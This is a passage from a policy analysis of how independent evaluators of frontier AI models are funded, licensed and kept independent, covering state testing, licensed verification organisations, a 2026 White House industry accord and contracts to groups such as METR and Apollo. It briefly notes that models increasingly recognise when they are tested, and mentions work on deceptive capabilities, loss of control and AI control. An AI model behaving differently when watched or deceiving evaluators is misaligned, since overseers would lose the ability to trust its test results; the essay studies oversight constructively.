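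I find no difficulty with that reply where the evaluator keeps its own route to the model.

An evaluator with both direct access to a developer's models and access through an institute may keep one if the developer withdraws the other. But an evaluator that can work only through the institute needs the consent of both the developer and the officials, which is worse than needing only the developer's. Adan and colleagues propose conditions for joint tests that would help: direct access to the models, written terms that last several years, and the right to publish separately and keep using the tools.

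Institutes may also lack the most important kind of access, and a partnership cannot give an evaluator access that the institute doesn't have. Models increasingly recognise when they are being tested, which makes their good behaviour in a test less informative. Apollo Research and AVERI therefore want evaluators to be able to look inside the models. Apollo warns that without deeper access, governments and outside evaluators may soon struggle to verify claims about loss of control.

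### A shared outlook

Evaluators, officials and developers' staff could be formally separate and still miss the same things. Kalkar and colleagues write that the pool of qualified evaluators is small and overlaps heavily with the staff of frontier companies. They quote Bogen, O'Shaughnessy and Gueorguieva, who see "much cultural or social entanglement" between evaluators and developers' employees, and "similar schools of thought" about AI risk. The danger is an ideological "monoculture" in which nobody questions the shared assumptions.

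Bak-Coleman argues that billionaires who invest in AI companies also fund the charities that set up evaluators, and that staff move freely between the companies, charities and evaluators. Much of the funding comes from effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good and has made AI risk one of its priorities. He applies a test from METR's own conflict-of-interest policy, which is whether a reasonable outsider who knew all the details would have materially less trust in the assessment. For the recent jobs that AEF-1's employment check misses, he points to the scientific journal PNAS, which treats competing interests from the previous 48 months as relevant.

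A common background undermines an evaluation only if it affects what people look for or how they read the results, and people with other views have little say. Suppose a nonprofit and an institute each have a 20% chance of overlooking a serious fault in a model. If their mistakes are unrelated, both will overlook it only 4% of the time (0.2 × 0.2). If they learned from the same mentors and work from the same list of threats, they may overlook the same faults, in which case the figure stays at 20%. A minister who treated their two reassuring reports as independent would then think the risk of a mistake was one-fifth of its actual size.

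Experts may agree simply because of what they know. The outlook critics describe is serious concern about catastrophic AI risk, which gives evaluators little reason to go easy on developers. It is more likely to make them neglect everyday harms, such as unfair decisions about jobs or benefits. Government backing did not create this outlook, and could dilute it if institutes hired people from public health or the intelligence services, but not if they recruit from the same small pool as everyone else.

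The signatories of the AI Evaluator Forum's open letter want each frontier company to admit several evaluation organisations with different viewpoints, and to encourage them to report where their conclusions differ. That helps only if the organisations think differently. Kalkar and colleagues suggest testing how good evaluators are with a method from forensic science, which mixes simulated cases into examiners' routine work without telling them which ones are simulated. Researchers could use the same method to measure a shared outlook, by planting known faults in some of the models that a nonprofit and an institute both test and counting how often both miss the same faults.

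## Should the state test models itself or license others to do it?

A government that wants outsiders to scrutinise AI models must decide who will do the work. It can test the models itself and hire specialists for the parts its own staff cannot do, which is roughly what AISI does. This approach has supporters in the British government and among academics. It can instead license private evaluators and leave the testing to them, an option popular with American state legislators and several groups of policy researchers. Or it can let each developer pick its own auditor and endorse that arrangement, which is what the Trump administration and six large technology companies settled on in September 2026.

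### State testing

In *Public vs Private Bodies* (2024), Stein, Gandhi and colleagues looked at whether public or private bodies do the auditing in nine other industries. Their cases, most of them American, include aircraft safety, medical software, company accounts, radio devices and cybersecurity at nuclear power stations. They divided each audit into three jobs: developing the tests, collecting the evidence and judging it. In civil aviation, public bodies do much of the work in all three. For radio devices, private auditors collect and judge the evidence about security, and the government assesses only the auditors.

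The researchers explain the difference mainly by what they call criticality. An audit is critical if a failure could badly hurt people outside the industry, the risks are uncertain, a company's claims are expensive to check, and checking them exposes sensitive information. Public bodies did more of the auditing where criticality was high and where a few companies dominated the market.

Stein and colleagues use this to derive a three-step procedure for deciding who should audit AI. The first step is to judge how critical the audit is. Critical audits need a public body or a firm appointed by one, because auditors want repeat work. A firm improves its chances of getting it by doing the job well if the government appoints it, but by being lenient if the developer does. The researchers describe this as an ideal, since in practice many publicly appointed auditors have conflicts of interest, such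 as a consulting business. The second step is to assess efficiency, meaning who already has the staff, skills and access, or could build them at reasonable cost. A public body cannot test every new radio device, for example, so private firms have to do most of that testing. The last step is to match each kind of audit to the auditors whose independence and capacity suit it.

Under this procedure, the state and private auditors would each have a role in evaluating AI. The state should take a direct part in tests that concern critical risks such as threats to national security, that require access to a model's internal workings, and that expose sensitive information. Private auditors under public oversight could review how a company governs itself and protects its systems, because other industries already have mature methods for this. They could also run standard benchmarks, which need only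 the model's answers. Because few companies train frontier models, even a slow public body might keep up with the audits.

Stein and colleagues estimate that a jurisdiction the size of the United States would need hundreds of public auditing staff. They took the number of public auditors in other industries and scaled it to an American AI industry worth $25 billion in 2024. This gave 100 to 200 staff based on medical devices, 600 to 900 based on aviation, and 1,250 to 2,000 based on nuclear cybersecurity. They call these rough approximations, and revenue is a poor guide to workload because a developer can double its sales without releasing another model. Their assumption that some threats would take up to a dozen people to investigate may be more useful. Five such threats in one model could occupy 60 people, which AISI, with a little over 100 technical staff, could manage for one model at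 a time.

Stein and colleagues compared who audits each industry but did not measure how well the audits work. They rated each industry from 1 (low) to 3 (high) on features such as risk, uncertainty and market concentration, and averaged the ratings. The averages for the nine cases run from 1.43 for company accounts and radio devices to 2.66 for nuclear cybersecurity. They gave AI a range, from 1.7 to 2.86, which leaves its position among these industries open. At the bottom of that range, AI rates slightly below cybersecurity for power grids, and at the top it rates above every industry in the study. The argument for state testing is therefore strong mainly for people who already think AI could be about as dangerous as nuclear power. The break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026 makes the bottom of the range harder to defend.

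State testing may also be a step towards licensing. According to the researchers, public bodies in aviation and medical devices learned from their access to companies, wrote more standardised guidance and over time let private auditors take over some of the work. This is a good argument against licensing evaluators now, because an agency that has never tested a frontier model will struggle to tell a competent evaluator from an incompetent one.

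### How licensing would work

*Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* describes a detailed design for a system of licensed evaluators, called independent verification organizations (IVOs). A "designation and oversight body" would decide who qualifies. This could be a government agency or a nonprofit such as ABET, which accredits American engineering degrees. Nobody has yet settled how to certify AI evaluators or validate their methods, so the body would begin by checking technical skill, knowledge of the relevant field and quality control, which it can already assess. Each licence would cover one category of work, so an IVO licensed to assess AI tutors in classrooms could not use that licence to test a model's hacking ability.

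Suppose a law requires someone to check whether a new model can help people carry out cyberattacks. Under this design, interested IVOs would each submit a plan stating the question, the version of the model, the methods, the evidence they need and the price. A committee in which developers have no vote would choose among the plans. If the developer refused to hand over some of the evidence, an arbitration authority would make a binding decision. The IVO would have to record any later change to its plan, and its report would have to separate the results of planned tests from exploratory findings. The developer could respond to the findings, and a panel of other IVOs would look into technical disputes.

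The oversight body would inspect a sample of finished evaluations, including some chosen at random and some that had drawn credible complaints. It would accept each one, accept it with corrections or judge it materially deficient. An IVO with serious or repeated failures would get no new assignments and could lose its licence.

Brundage and colleagues propose something similar for frontier developers, but the audits would cover the whole company instead of one model or product. An auditor would examine the company's models, its security, its internal use of models and how its managers make safety decisions. The proposal defines four "AI Assurance Levels" for how much confidence an audit deserves. The first is the best of current practice, in which the auditor relies heavily on what the company provides. At the second, which the paper recommends as a near-term goal for the leading developers,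 the auditor sees more private information and relies less on the company's word. At the fourth, an auditor could rule out significant deception by the company. Nobody can yet reach the third or fourth level. A nonprofit would accredit the auditors and could withdraw accreditation, while the government would give final approval to the nonprofit's standards.

The paper's contributors include staff of METR, Apollo, Transluce and AVERI, which could all gain work or influence from such a system. They also know better than most people what current audits miss, and their grading scale makes it harder for an auditor to present a shallow review as a thorough one.

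### The laws so far

American legislators have begun to build parts of this system. Kalkar and colleagues compare the main measures as they stood in October 2026.

| Measure | Status | Who licenses the evaluator | Who must undergo a check | Other provisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 813 | Law, passed September 2026 | The state's Government Operations Agency | Nobody | Organisations that want IVO status must obtain it by 2028 |
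| Connecticut HB 5222 | Law, passed May 2026 | Department of Consumer Protection | Nobody | A pilot with up to five IVOs; companies that pass can get "evidentiary support" in civil cases |
| Illinois SB 315 | Law, July 2026 | No body named; auditors must be competent and financially independent of frontier companies | Large frontier developers, every year from 2028 | Covers catastrophic risks |
| Great American AI Act | Discussion draft, June 2026 | Mainly CAISI | Developers of frontier models, twice a year | Protects IVOs from lawsuits except for wilful misconduct; overrides some state AI laws |
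| FRONTIER AI Act | Bill before Congress since July 2026 | Commerce Department | Very large frontier developers, twice a year | CAISI would also write evaluation frameworks and standards |

None of the three state laws both requires developers to be checked and gives a public body control over who does the checking. California and Connecticut will have licensed evaluators, but developers won't have to use them. Illinois will require audits, but no one will license the auditors, so each developer will apparently have to find one that meets the law's general conditions. California has also passed AB 1405, which requires AI auditors to register with the state by 2029, but a register is a weaker control than a licence.

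Both federal proposals would combine the two approaches, and neither looks close to becoming law. Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* reported at the end of September that President Trump still opposed federal legislation and that Congress was at an impasse. House Speaker Mike Johnson said advances in the technology had made the legislative ideas in an earlier House report obsolete. Public opinion is more favourable. Kalkar and colleagues cite a Quinnipiac University poll in which 86% of Americans supported independent safety standards for AI developers, even if they slowed development.

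Connecticut's offer of help in court gives companies a reason to volunteer, but it also makes a lenient IVO more valuable to them, because a favourable finding may protect them from people they have harmed. The immunity in the Great American AI Act would prevent developers from suing an IVO to punish it for a harsh report, but it would also prevent accident victims from suing an IVO that had done careless work. The bill would therefore rely on the threat of losing a licence to keep IVOs careful.

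### Who pays the licensed evaluator

A licence does little to make an evaluator independent if the developer still chooses and pays it. Before the 2008 financial crisis, American banks paid government-designated agencies to rate the securities they sold. A bank that did not get the top rating from one agency could go to another. Kalkar and colleagues use this history to argue that licensed evaluators will be lenient if developers can shop around.

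A developer that shops around for an evaluator can distort results even if every evaluator is honest. Suppose five licensed IVOs each have a 30% chance, independently of the others, of judging a developer's borderline safeguards adequate. If a neutral body assigns one IVO, the developer has a 30% chance of passing. If the developer can find out how all five would judge its safeguards before hiring one, the chance that at least one would pass it is about 83% (1 − 0.7⁵).

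Kalkar and colleagues would prevent this with a compulsory pooled fund. Developers would pay fees in advance on a sliding scale, and a separate administrator would select and pay the IVOs. The administrator would release money when an IVO completed agreed stages of work, whatever the IVO had found, and would not see the detailed findings. Part of the fund would stay in reserve for repeat tests and incidents, and neither the developers nor the original evaluator could veto its use. The fund would also pay for training and for new evaluators to enter the market.

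Compulsory fees have good precedents. Since 1992, American drug companies have paid fees that fund the Food and Drug Administration's reviews of their clinical trials, and listed companies pay for the board that oversees their auditors. Voluntary funds are less secure. Meta put $130 million into an irrevocable trust for its Oversight Board, which hears appeals against the company's content decisions. The board's members have contracts with the trust rather than Meta, but the board still relies on Meta to replenish it.

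Nicholas Garcia and Caroline Siegel Singh propose a federal clearinghouse that would accredit auditors, fund them and assign them to audits (*We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse*, Federation of American Scientists, 2026). Developers would choose whether to pay its fees. This makes the scheme easier to start, but a developer that expects a bad audit can stay out, and one that has just had a bad audit can leave. If six developers paid equal fees and one left, the clearinghouse would lose a sixth of its fee income. Its managers would therefore have some of the incentive to please developers that the scheme is meant to remove.

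Garcia and Siegel Singh prefer private auditors partly because they expect federal agencies to become more partisan. They cite two Supreme Court cases: *Loper Bright*, which ended the courts' practice of deferring to agencies' reasonable readings of unclear laws, and *Slaughter*, which concerned the president's power to dismiss the heads of independent agencies. But a federal clearinghouse could come under the same pressure, because a president who wanted gentler audits could influence the people who assign the auditors. Brundage and colleagues leave the question more open. They want standard terms that stop companies from shopping for auditors, and call for urgent work on other ways to pay auditors.

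A compulsory fund is the better design because developers cannot withhold money from it, but it needs a law that Congress shows little sign of passing. A state could set one up first. Illinois already requires audits, so it would only have to add the fund and someone to run it.

### Whether a licensor should also test

Kalkar and colleagues say that the body that licenses evaluators should not run evaluations itself, because doing both would create a conflict of interest. The Great American AI Act would create that conflict by making CAISI, which already tests models, the main licensor.

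For example, suppose CAISI tests a model in March and finds no serious problem, but in September a licensed IVO reports that the same model can help an amateur break into a hospital's network. CAISI then has to review the quality of the IVO's work. Accepting the report would suggest that CAISI's own test missed something important, while calling it deficient would protect CAISI's reputation and damage the IVO's. Even a scrupulous official would find it hard to judge the report fairly. An IVO that expected trouble might keep its conclusions close to CAISI's, and the state would then be paying for a second opinion that wasn't fully independent.

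The opposing argument is that a licensor needs practice in testing, because one that never tests anything could end up only checking paperwork. Stein and colleagues advise state institutes to build expertise by doing audits themselves as well as reviewing the audits of others. In their nuclear case, public bodies judge the cybersecurity evidence and oversee the auditing.

Experience of testing is useful to a licensor, but it can get that experience without testing the models its licensees assess. It could hire experienced evaluators or practise on older models. CAISI could also go on testing while a separate body issued the licences, which is closer to what Brundage and colleagues have in mind. The FRONTIER AI Act only partly separates the licensor from CAISI, because it gives licensing to the Commerce Department and the writing of standards to CAISI, which is part of that department.

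### Developers choose their own auditors

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, which now owns the AI developer xAI, signed a "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities". It asks each company to adopt internal controls on its models, give staff the power to oversee them, hire an outside auditor, and set up a board committee to review the results. According to NPR's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026), the auditor is to assess whether the company's controls are working. The accord is voluntary. Trump called it "morally binding", and the White House announced no means of enforcing it.

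The government's own role has been to organise the companies' work and press them to do it. *White House’s AI task force gets to work* (Gold, 2026) reported in October that a White House task force had formally adopted its charter. On 3 December the task force met the companies and announced dates. The companies agreed to hire an external auditor by 31 December 2026 and to have minimum standards for their controls in place by 31 January 2027. They also aim to have held a first board review by then. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) pointed out that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

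Even the auditor's job is a little unclear. The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* quotes the White House as saying that companies would "form an internal team and hire an external auditor to monitor model safety". This could mean that the auditor will monitor the models, or that the internal team will monitor them and the auditor will check the team. The first would be a much larger task.

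Supporters see the accord as a way to get safeguards without slowing the industry down. Robles (2026), in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*, reported that the vice president praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies over regulating them. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, told reporters that the agreement was "a start". Writing for the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, Londono (2026) called it "in many ways a positive step" in *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, but thought it left other questions about governing frontier AI unanswered. Supporters can also point out that the accord should put auditors inside six companies about three months after the signing, while the audits Illinois requires will not begin until 2028. According to the accord's text, it may make sense to turn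 the steps into law over time.

Critics doubt that companies will police themselves well. Robin Jia, a computer scientist at the University of Southern California, told NPR he was sceptical of putting "so much faith in self-policing", and cited the recent hacking incidents. Alex Pascal of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center said that only legal liability, regulation and an end to the race between developers would reduce the harm. Avani Desai, who runs the cybersecurity assessment firm Schellman, asked who would audit the auditors. She called the deal's weakness a "giant loophole" in *Schellman CEO* (Desai, 2026). Her firm sells accredited AI assurance, so it would profit from stricter rules about who may audit, but her question is fair. The commitments the White House listed in December don't include any qualification for the auditor.

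Kalkar and colleagues worry that the accord will weaken independent verification in general. If the public hears that an "independent external auditor" has approved a company, few people will ask whether the company chose that auditor and wrote its terms. Legislators may also feel less need to act. But the accord could also give auditors experience and get companies used to outside scrutiny, which would make a later law easier to write. It will do more good if the companies choose demanding auditors and let them publish, so the auditors' names and contracts that emerge after 31 December will help show how useful the accord is likely to be.

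### Where each arrangement is weakest

The three arrangements protect the four powers of an independent evaluator to different degrees.

| | State tests with hired specialists | State licenses IVOs through a pooled fund | Developer chooses its auditor |
|---|---|---|---|
| What to test | Officials decide | Lawmakers set the risks, and the fund assigns the work | The developer's own controls set the subject |
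| Methods | Free for state staff; contracts bind the specialists | The IVO writes the plan, within minimum standards | The contract decides |
| Publication | Officials can withhold results | The public gets a standard summary | Reports go to the developer's board |
| Continuity | Depends on public budgets | Depends on quality reviews and the licence | Depends on the developer |

The main weakness of state testing is that governments may not publish the results. Stein and colleagues would have only the state run the tests that expose the most sensitive information, and governments have the strongest reasons to keep those results secret. They left transparency and enforcement out of their main analysis for brevity, so their procedure helps a government decide who should test a model but gives it no reason to publish the results.

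Licensing is weakest on the choice of what to test. A licensed evaluator tests what the law requires and, like one with a single large contract, may have little time for tests of its own. Ohio's HB 628, a bill from December 2025 that had not passed by October 2026, would avoid this by letting each IVO choose the risks it assesses, but an IVO could then choose risks on which its clients do well. A pooled fund could instead set aside some money for tests that evaluators propose.

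Licensing would reduce the publication problem but not remove it. In Kalkar and colleagues' design, the full report goes to the developer and the oversight body, and also to a regulator or court if the developer has to correct something. Everyone else gets a statement of what the IVO tested, the overall result and its limits. That is more than a government has to release about its own tests, but outside researchers still couldn't check the IVO's reasoning.

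The accord is weakest on continuity, and an auditor's wish to be hired again can weaken the other three powers too. Developers could reduce the problem without a new law by hiring auditors for several years at a time and giving up the right to dismiss them early. The December deadlines require only that each company hire an auditor.

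## Government contracts and grants to evaluators

Governments pay evaluators for some of their work, but the recorded payments are small compared with philanthropic funding. Most of the evidence comes from British procurement notices, a European tender and the evaluators' own web pages. These sources give the prices of a handful of contracts and very few of their terms.

### What AISI has bought

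On 1 July 2025, DSIT, AISI's parent department, signed a £5 million contract with Rethink Priorities UK for research and evaluations on the cyber and autonomous capabilities of AI models. Rethink Priorities is a research nonprofit that also serves as the legal and administrative host for other projects. DSIT had first estimated the contract's value at £2.5 million and gave no reason for the doubling in its award notice.

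DSIT invited competing bids through a purchasing system for AI services, in which departments approach suppliers they have already approved, although the notice lists the procedure as an award "without prior publication of a call for competition". DSIT received 18 bids, 13 of them from small and medium-sized organisations. Quality counted for 70% of the score, price for 20% and social value (wider benefits such as training or local jobs) for 10%.

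The notice names Rethink Priorities UK, with an address in Eastbourne, but no research team or subcontractor, so it is hard to find out whose expertise the government is buying. If a specialist costs £150,000 a year including overheads, £5 million pays for about 33 person-years of work, enough for a sizeable team. The team could be Rethink's own staff, a project it hosts or people from another evaluator. Without their names, outsiders cannot check whether any of them recently worked for a developer or also test models for one.

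AISI seems to have more bargaining power with suppliers than the Frontier AI Taskforce had in 2023. The Taskforce had hardly anyone to ask for help, but two years later AISI could choose among 18 suppliers that bid. Few other customers want this kind of work, so a supplier that loses AISI's business may struggle to replace it.

AISI has also made much smaller purchases of tests. In October 2024, DSIT hired Smarter Society, a company, to run a fund for outside evaluations under a £2.3 million contract that ended on 31 March 2025. The aim, according to DSIT (2025), was to "massively increase the number of evaluations in our suite". DSIT published the notice on 9 October 2025, six months after the contract ended.

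During those months AISI ran a bounty for tests of autonomous capabilities, such as whether a model can copy itself across the internet. The dates match the fund's, though neither AISI nor DSIT has named Smarter Society as the bounty's administrator. According to AISI's *Opening our dangerous capabilities evaluation and agent scaffoldings bounty*, applicants sent in a design by 14 December 2024, and AISI's technical staff chose which ones to take forward. The chosen applicants got £2,000 for computing and had until 15 March 2025 to build the test. AISI paid the main reward only if the finished test met its criteria. It expected to pay £100 to £200 per hour of development, or £3,000 to £15,000 for a typical successful task, and more for exceptional ones.

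It is unclear whether the £2.3 million included these rewards or only the cost of running the scheme. It probably included them, because £2.3 million would be a very high fee for five months of administration. If all of it had gone to builders, it would have paid for between about 135 tasks at the highest usual reward and 460 at the lowest, including the £2,000 per task for computing.

A bounty creates little lasting dependence, because the builder's relationship with the funder ends once the reward is paid. It also does nothing for an evaluator's continuity, because an organisation with salaries to pay cannot plan around a £15,000 reward that it might not win. METR's role in the scheme was closer to adviser than supplier. AISI thanked METR for its guidance, and METR had run a similar bounty for agent tasks in December 2023, according to METR's *Updates*.

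Apollo's early contract was more conventional. In a review of its first year, Apollo Research (2024) said AISI had contracted it to build evaluations of deceptive capabilities, which the two organisations were developing together. Apollo did not give the price. By then it had received money from seven philanthropic sources and two commercial contracts, but it did not say whether the AISI work was one of the two. In the same year it also red-teamed a service for customising OpenAI's models before OpenAI released it. Despite the government contract, Apollo's leaders spent much of their time raising money, and it lost some candidates and staff to industry because it could not match the salaries or make firm offers quickly.

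Under the smallest of these contracts, in October 2025, AISI paid SaferAI, a Paris-based organisation that works on AI risk management, £63,542.92 to review AISI's own methods of assessing risk. DSIT's *Justification* (2025) records a single bid and attributes the lack of competition to "technical reasons". AISI chose and paid its own reviewer, as developers will do under the September 2026 accord. The sum is too small to make many organisations dependent on AISI, but a reviewer hoping for more work from it would still have a reason to be lenient.

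### Grants

AISI's Challenge Fund has £5 million to award in grants of up to £200,000, according to Werner's *UK Launches £5M AI Security Challenge Fund to Tackle Critical Risks* (2025). Research Connect's *AISI Challenge Fund* lists the fund's priorities as safeguards, control, alignment and societal resilience. METR and Redwood Research already study control, which means keeping an AI system from doing harm even if it is trying to. An evaluator in this field could accept a grant without changing its research agenda much.

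The fund is open to universities and nonprofits in any country. On those terms, Apollo would have been eligible as a nonprofit but would not be as a public benefit corporation. This is odd, since Apollo still does much the same research and is now also answerable to investors.

An earlier programme, the Systemic AI Safety grants, is less about testing models. It is worth £8.5 million in total. Its first phase made £4 million available for research on risks that arise when particular sectors deploy AI, according to the UK government's *Research programme to ensure UK economy uses AI to grow safely*. AISI puts its total grant funding at more than £15 million.

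METR is the clearest case of an evaluator supported by AISI. It thanks AISI alongside foundations, pooled funds and individual donors, which suggests a grant rather than a fee for services. METR does not state the amount or name the programme.

### Brussels and Washington

The European AI Office has bought outside help on a larger scale, through a tender for technical assistance on AI safety. The EU AI Act Newsletter gives the tender's value as €9.08 million, while Licitatia.ro's *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025), a copy of the July 2025 notice, gives €9.33 million. The AI Office needs this help to enforce the AI Act, which lets it evaluate general-purpose models itself and lets the Commission restrict a model's availability.

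The tender has six lots. *Your AI safety org could get EU funding up to €9.08M*, a post urging safety organisations to bid, lists €2 million for cyber offence, €1.8 million each for loss of control and for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) risks, and €1.2 million for harmful manipulation. That leaves about €2.3 million of the €9.08 million total for the last two lots, which cover sociotechnical risks and software for testing agents. The equal funding for loss of control and CBRN risks is evidence against the view that government customers will pull evaluators towards traditional security threats, at least in the EU.

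METR says its contract with the AI Office provides "a small part" of its total income. The contract probably falls under the tender's third lot, because its subject, loss of control, and the phrase "technical assistance" both match that lot. However, METR does not name the tender or say whether it has partners.

More is public about the CBRN lot. FAR.AI, an AI safety nonprofit founded in 2022, leads a consortium with SaferAI and SecureBio, a nonprofit that studies biological threats. *FAR.AI Selected to Lead EU AI Act CBRN Risk Consortium* (2026) lists three subcontractors: the research organisation GovAI, Nemesys Insights and Equistamp. Over three years, the group will build risk models and benchmarks, assess frontier models and brief the Commission. If the six organisations shared €1.8 million equally, each would get €100,000 a year, which might pay for one researcher, though the leading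 partners will presumably get more. FAR.AI is also a subcontractor on the manipulation lot.

The AI Office chose a consultancy, Technopolis Group, rather than an evaluator for the sociotechnical work. Technopolis had already helped the office prepare the code of practice for general-purpose AI.

CAISI also pays for outside work, though the evidence for this is limited. In their review of 2025, published in *SecureBio AI*, Mueller and Donoughe (2026) mention a "Bio R&D contract" with CAISI. SecureBio (2026) calls it a major government contract for biological threat evaluations but does not give its value. CAISI's agreement with OpenMined is a research agreement, so it brings OpenMined no government money.

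### How much of METR's income is public?

METR is the best worked example because it publishes more about its funding than most evaluators, but several of the figures still have to be guesses.

ProPublica's *Model Evaluation And Threat Research*, which summarizes METR's tax filings, shows that METR took in $13.6 million in 2024 and spent $8.2 million. Contributions made up 99.7% of the income and investments the rest. METR reported no "program services" income, meaning fees that a nonprofit earns by doing its work. This fits METR's statement that it takes no payment from developers, and it suggests that the European contract brought in no fees before 2025. METR could still have received money from AISI, because government grants count as contributions and ProPublica's summary does not separate them.

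In a more recent year, public money would make up about 6.5% of METR's income if all $13.6 million of its 2024 contributions came from private donors and it also received two public awards. The first is an AISI grant of £200,000, the most a Challenge Fund project can get. The second is the whole €1.8 million loss-of-control lot, spread evenly over three years at €600,000 a year. At round exchange rates of $1.30 to the pound and $1.15 to the euro, these come to $260,000 and $690,000. The public share is therefore $0.95 million out of $14.55 million.

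Each missing figure changes the answer:

| Assumption | AISI, per year | European AI Office, per year | Private income | Public share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting estimate | £200,000 | €600,000 | $13.6 million | 6.5% |
| METR has only a third of the European lot | £200,000 | €200,000 | $13.6 million | 3.5% |
| METR's donations have grown | £200,000 | €600,000 | $23.7 million | 3.9% |
| AISI gives ten times as much | £2 million | €600,000 | $13.6 million | 19.5% |

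The third row spreads METR's $71 million in recent commitments over three years and assumes that all of it is private money. METR has not said how many years the commitments cover. It had room to grow. METR's *Progress Report* (2025) said that each of its three main workstreams could make excellent use of about $5 million in 2026.

The estimate of METR's public funding depends mostly on how much AISI contributed. For governments to supply a third of METR's income, measured against its 2024 income, AISI would have to give about £4.7 million a year, which is nearly the whole Challenge Fund. A grant that large from the fund is very unlikely, but AISI could have paid METR in some other way. The best guess seems to be that governments supply 3% to 7% of METR's income, and a share above 20% would be surprising.

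The calculation also leaves out developers' contributions. METR has not put a price on the free tokens it receives (the units in which companies meter and charge for the use of their models). If those tokens would cost METR more than about $950,000 a year, developers contribute more than the starting estimate attributes to governments. A bill that large is plausible for an organisation that runs agents on tasks lasting many hours.

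METR may not be free to fill these gaps. Its *How we protect confidential information* (2026) describes a policy that covers funding, among other subjects, and sorts sensitive information into six levels of secrecy. Funders sometimes ask for privacy, and a nonprofit may have good reasons to agree. AISI has less excuse because it spends public money. It could publish the value of each grant to an evaluator, as DSIT already does for contracts.

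The same estimate for Apollo is nearly useless because Apollo has published no amounts. It had 15 full-time staff in May 2024. If each cost £100,000 a year, its budget was about £1.5 million. A £100,000 contract from AISI would have been 7% of that, and a £500,000 contract would have been 33%.

### What the terms do

An evaluator's independence depends on the terms of its government funding as well as the share of its income that funding provides. A small contract with harsh terms can restrict an evaluator more than a large grant without them. Four kinds of term matter most, and the public documents cover some better than others.

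A contract's scope determines how much of the evaluator's time the customer directs. The European Commission's *Artificial Intelligence Act* tender notice lists the same tasks for all five risk lots, including workshops, new tests, reporting templates and regular briefings. The workshops give contractors some influence, because they and the AI Office use them to decide which scenarios and thresholds the later tests will use. The tasks also include "ad hoc and on demand services" such as red teaming, whose subjects the AI Office can choose after signing the contract. This is sensible for a regulator that cannot predict next year's models, but it means a small evaluator has to keep people available for work that somebody else will choose. AISI's bounty was more open, since applicants proposed their own ideas, but AISI set the technical standard and judged the results.

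**Ownership.** The Commission wants the new evaluation tools to be "private to the Commission". Secrecy is useful because a developer that obtains a test can train its model to pass it. But an evaluator that builds a private test for the Commission may be unable to run it on the next model and publish the score. Adan and colleagues count an evaluator's ability to repeat its own work as part of its independence. Evaluators can protect themselves by bringing tests they already own. SecureBio will adapt existing tests for the Commission, including its Virology Capabilities Test, and build new ones only where there are gaps. It can keep using the existing tests elsewhere.

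In its bounty announcement, AISI offered to buy or license the software that helps models act as agents, and it put its rules on intellectual property in separate documents. A licence can leave the builder free to use the tool in its own research, whereas a sale may not.

**Termination.** None of the three DSIT notices states when the department may end the contract early. If the customer can cancel a three-year contract with a month's notice, the evaluator can count on only one month of income. An evaluator's practical protection is its savings. Apollo aimed in 2024 to keep at least six months of spending in reserve. METR ended that year with net assets of $5.4 million, enough for almost eight months at its 2024 rate of spending. Savings on that scale let an evaluator refuse a bad instruction and survive losing the contract, which it probably couldn't do if it needed next month's payment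 for salaries.

**Publication consent.** If a ministry required its consent before publication, it would have the same control over an evaluator that developers had over METR through the non-disclosure agreements in its early pilots, even if the ministry never refused. None of the DSIT notices covers whether Rethink Priorities or SaferAI may publish their work. This matters most for SaferAI's review, because the customer is also the subject. If AISI could keep the review private, the public would learn its conclusions only if AISI liked them or felt obliged to share them.

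Of the four, publication consent and ownership do the most damage relative to the money involved. A £60,000 contract is too small to set an evaluator's agenda, but it can keep the evaluator silent on one subject. Governments could remove much of the problem by publishing these clauses with the award notice and redacting only what would expose the tests.

### What public money replaces

There is little sign so far that evaluators take less money from developers after winning government contracts, as they would if public funding made them independent of developers.

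Philanthropy has funded METR's independence from AI developers far more than government has. METR had no developer fees to replace, but its founder, Elizabeth Barnes, explained in *ElizabethBarnes's Quick takes* that it needed donations to compete with developers' salaries. At the time, METR still accepted gifts from developers' employees if they were not senior decision-makers and such gifts made up less than half its funding. It now refuses all such gifts. It was able to tighten this rule while large private donations were coming in, starting with its first institutional-scale funding through the Audacious Project, an initiative housed at TED.

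SecureBio is a better test, because it does sell to developers. During 2025 it licensed its evaluations to several frontier companies, assessed models for them before release and supplied data that helped them remove dangerous biology from their training material. That year it also won the CAISI contract, along with a multi-year grant from the philanthropic funder Coefficient Giving and several grants from what it calls the Foundation Model Forum, apparently the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that developers founded. Funding from all these sources grew at the same time. Mueller and Donoughe even describe licensing to developers as a step towards "a more durable model".

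Income from both the regulator and AI companies creates a conflict of interest for SecureBio that neither source would create alone. Its consortium is to assess frontier models for the EU's AI Office, and some of those models may come from companies that pay SecureBio for licences. SecureBio could lose a customer if it assesses a model harshly. The conflict is manageable if SecureBio tells the AI Office who its customers are and leaves their models to FAR.AI or another partner, but this would remove the biology specialists from the tests where they are most useful.

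Apollo's history supports the same conclusion. AISI was an early customer, but Apollo still turned to private investors in 2026. A larger or longer government contract might have changed that decision, but no government is known to have offered one.

The small amount of spending explains much of this. The three British contracts total £7.4 million and the European tender €9.08 million, which together is about $20 million at the same exchange rates. METR alone raised commitments of three and a half times that amount in half a year. Part of the $20 million goes to consultancies, software and administration, and the European share is spread over several years and many organisations.

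Public money therefore mostly adds to philanthropy, and there is no recorded case of it replacing developers' money. It could still matter a great deal to smaller evaluators. SaferAI and FAR.AI each gain a customer with legal power over developers, and a £200,000 grant might let a nonprofit without donors like METR's turn down a company's offer.

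## Joint testing and access to unreleased models

Judging by the public record, an independent evaluator's ties to a government rarely bring access to unreleased models, though such access would make those ties especially valuable. Government institutes have negotiated early access for their own staff, while METR, Apollo and Transluce have mostly got theirs by dealing directly with developers.

### How the institutes get access

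CAISI's early access goes back to August 2024, when it was still called the US AI Safety Institute. OpenAI and Anthropic each voluntarily agreed to let it test major new models before and after release, and to work with it on measuring and reducing risks.

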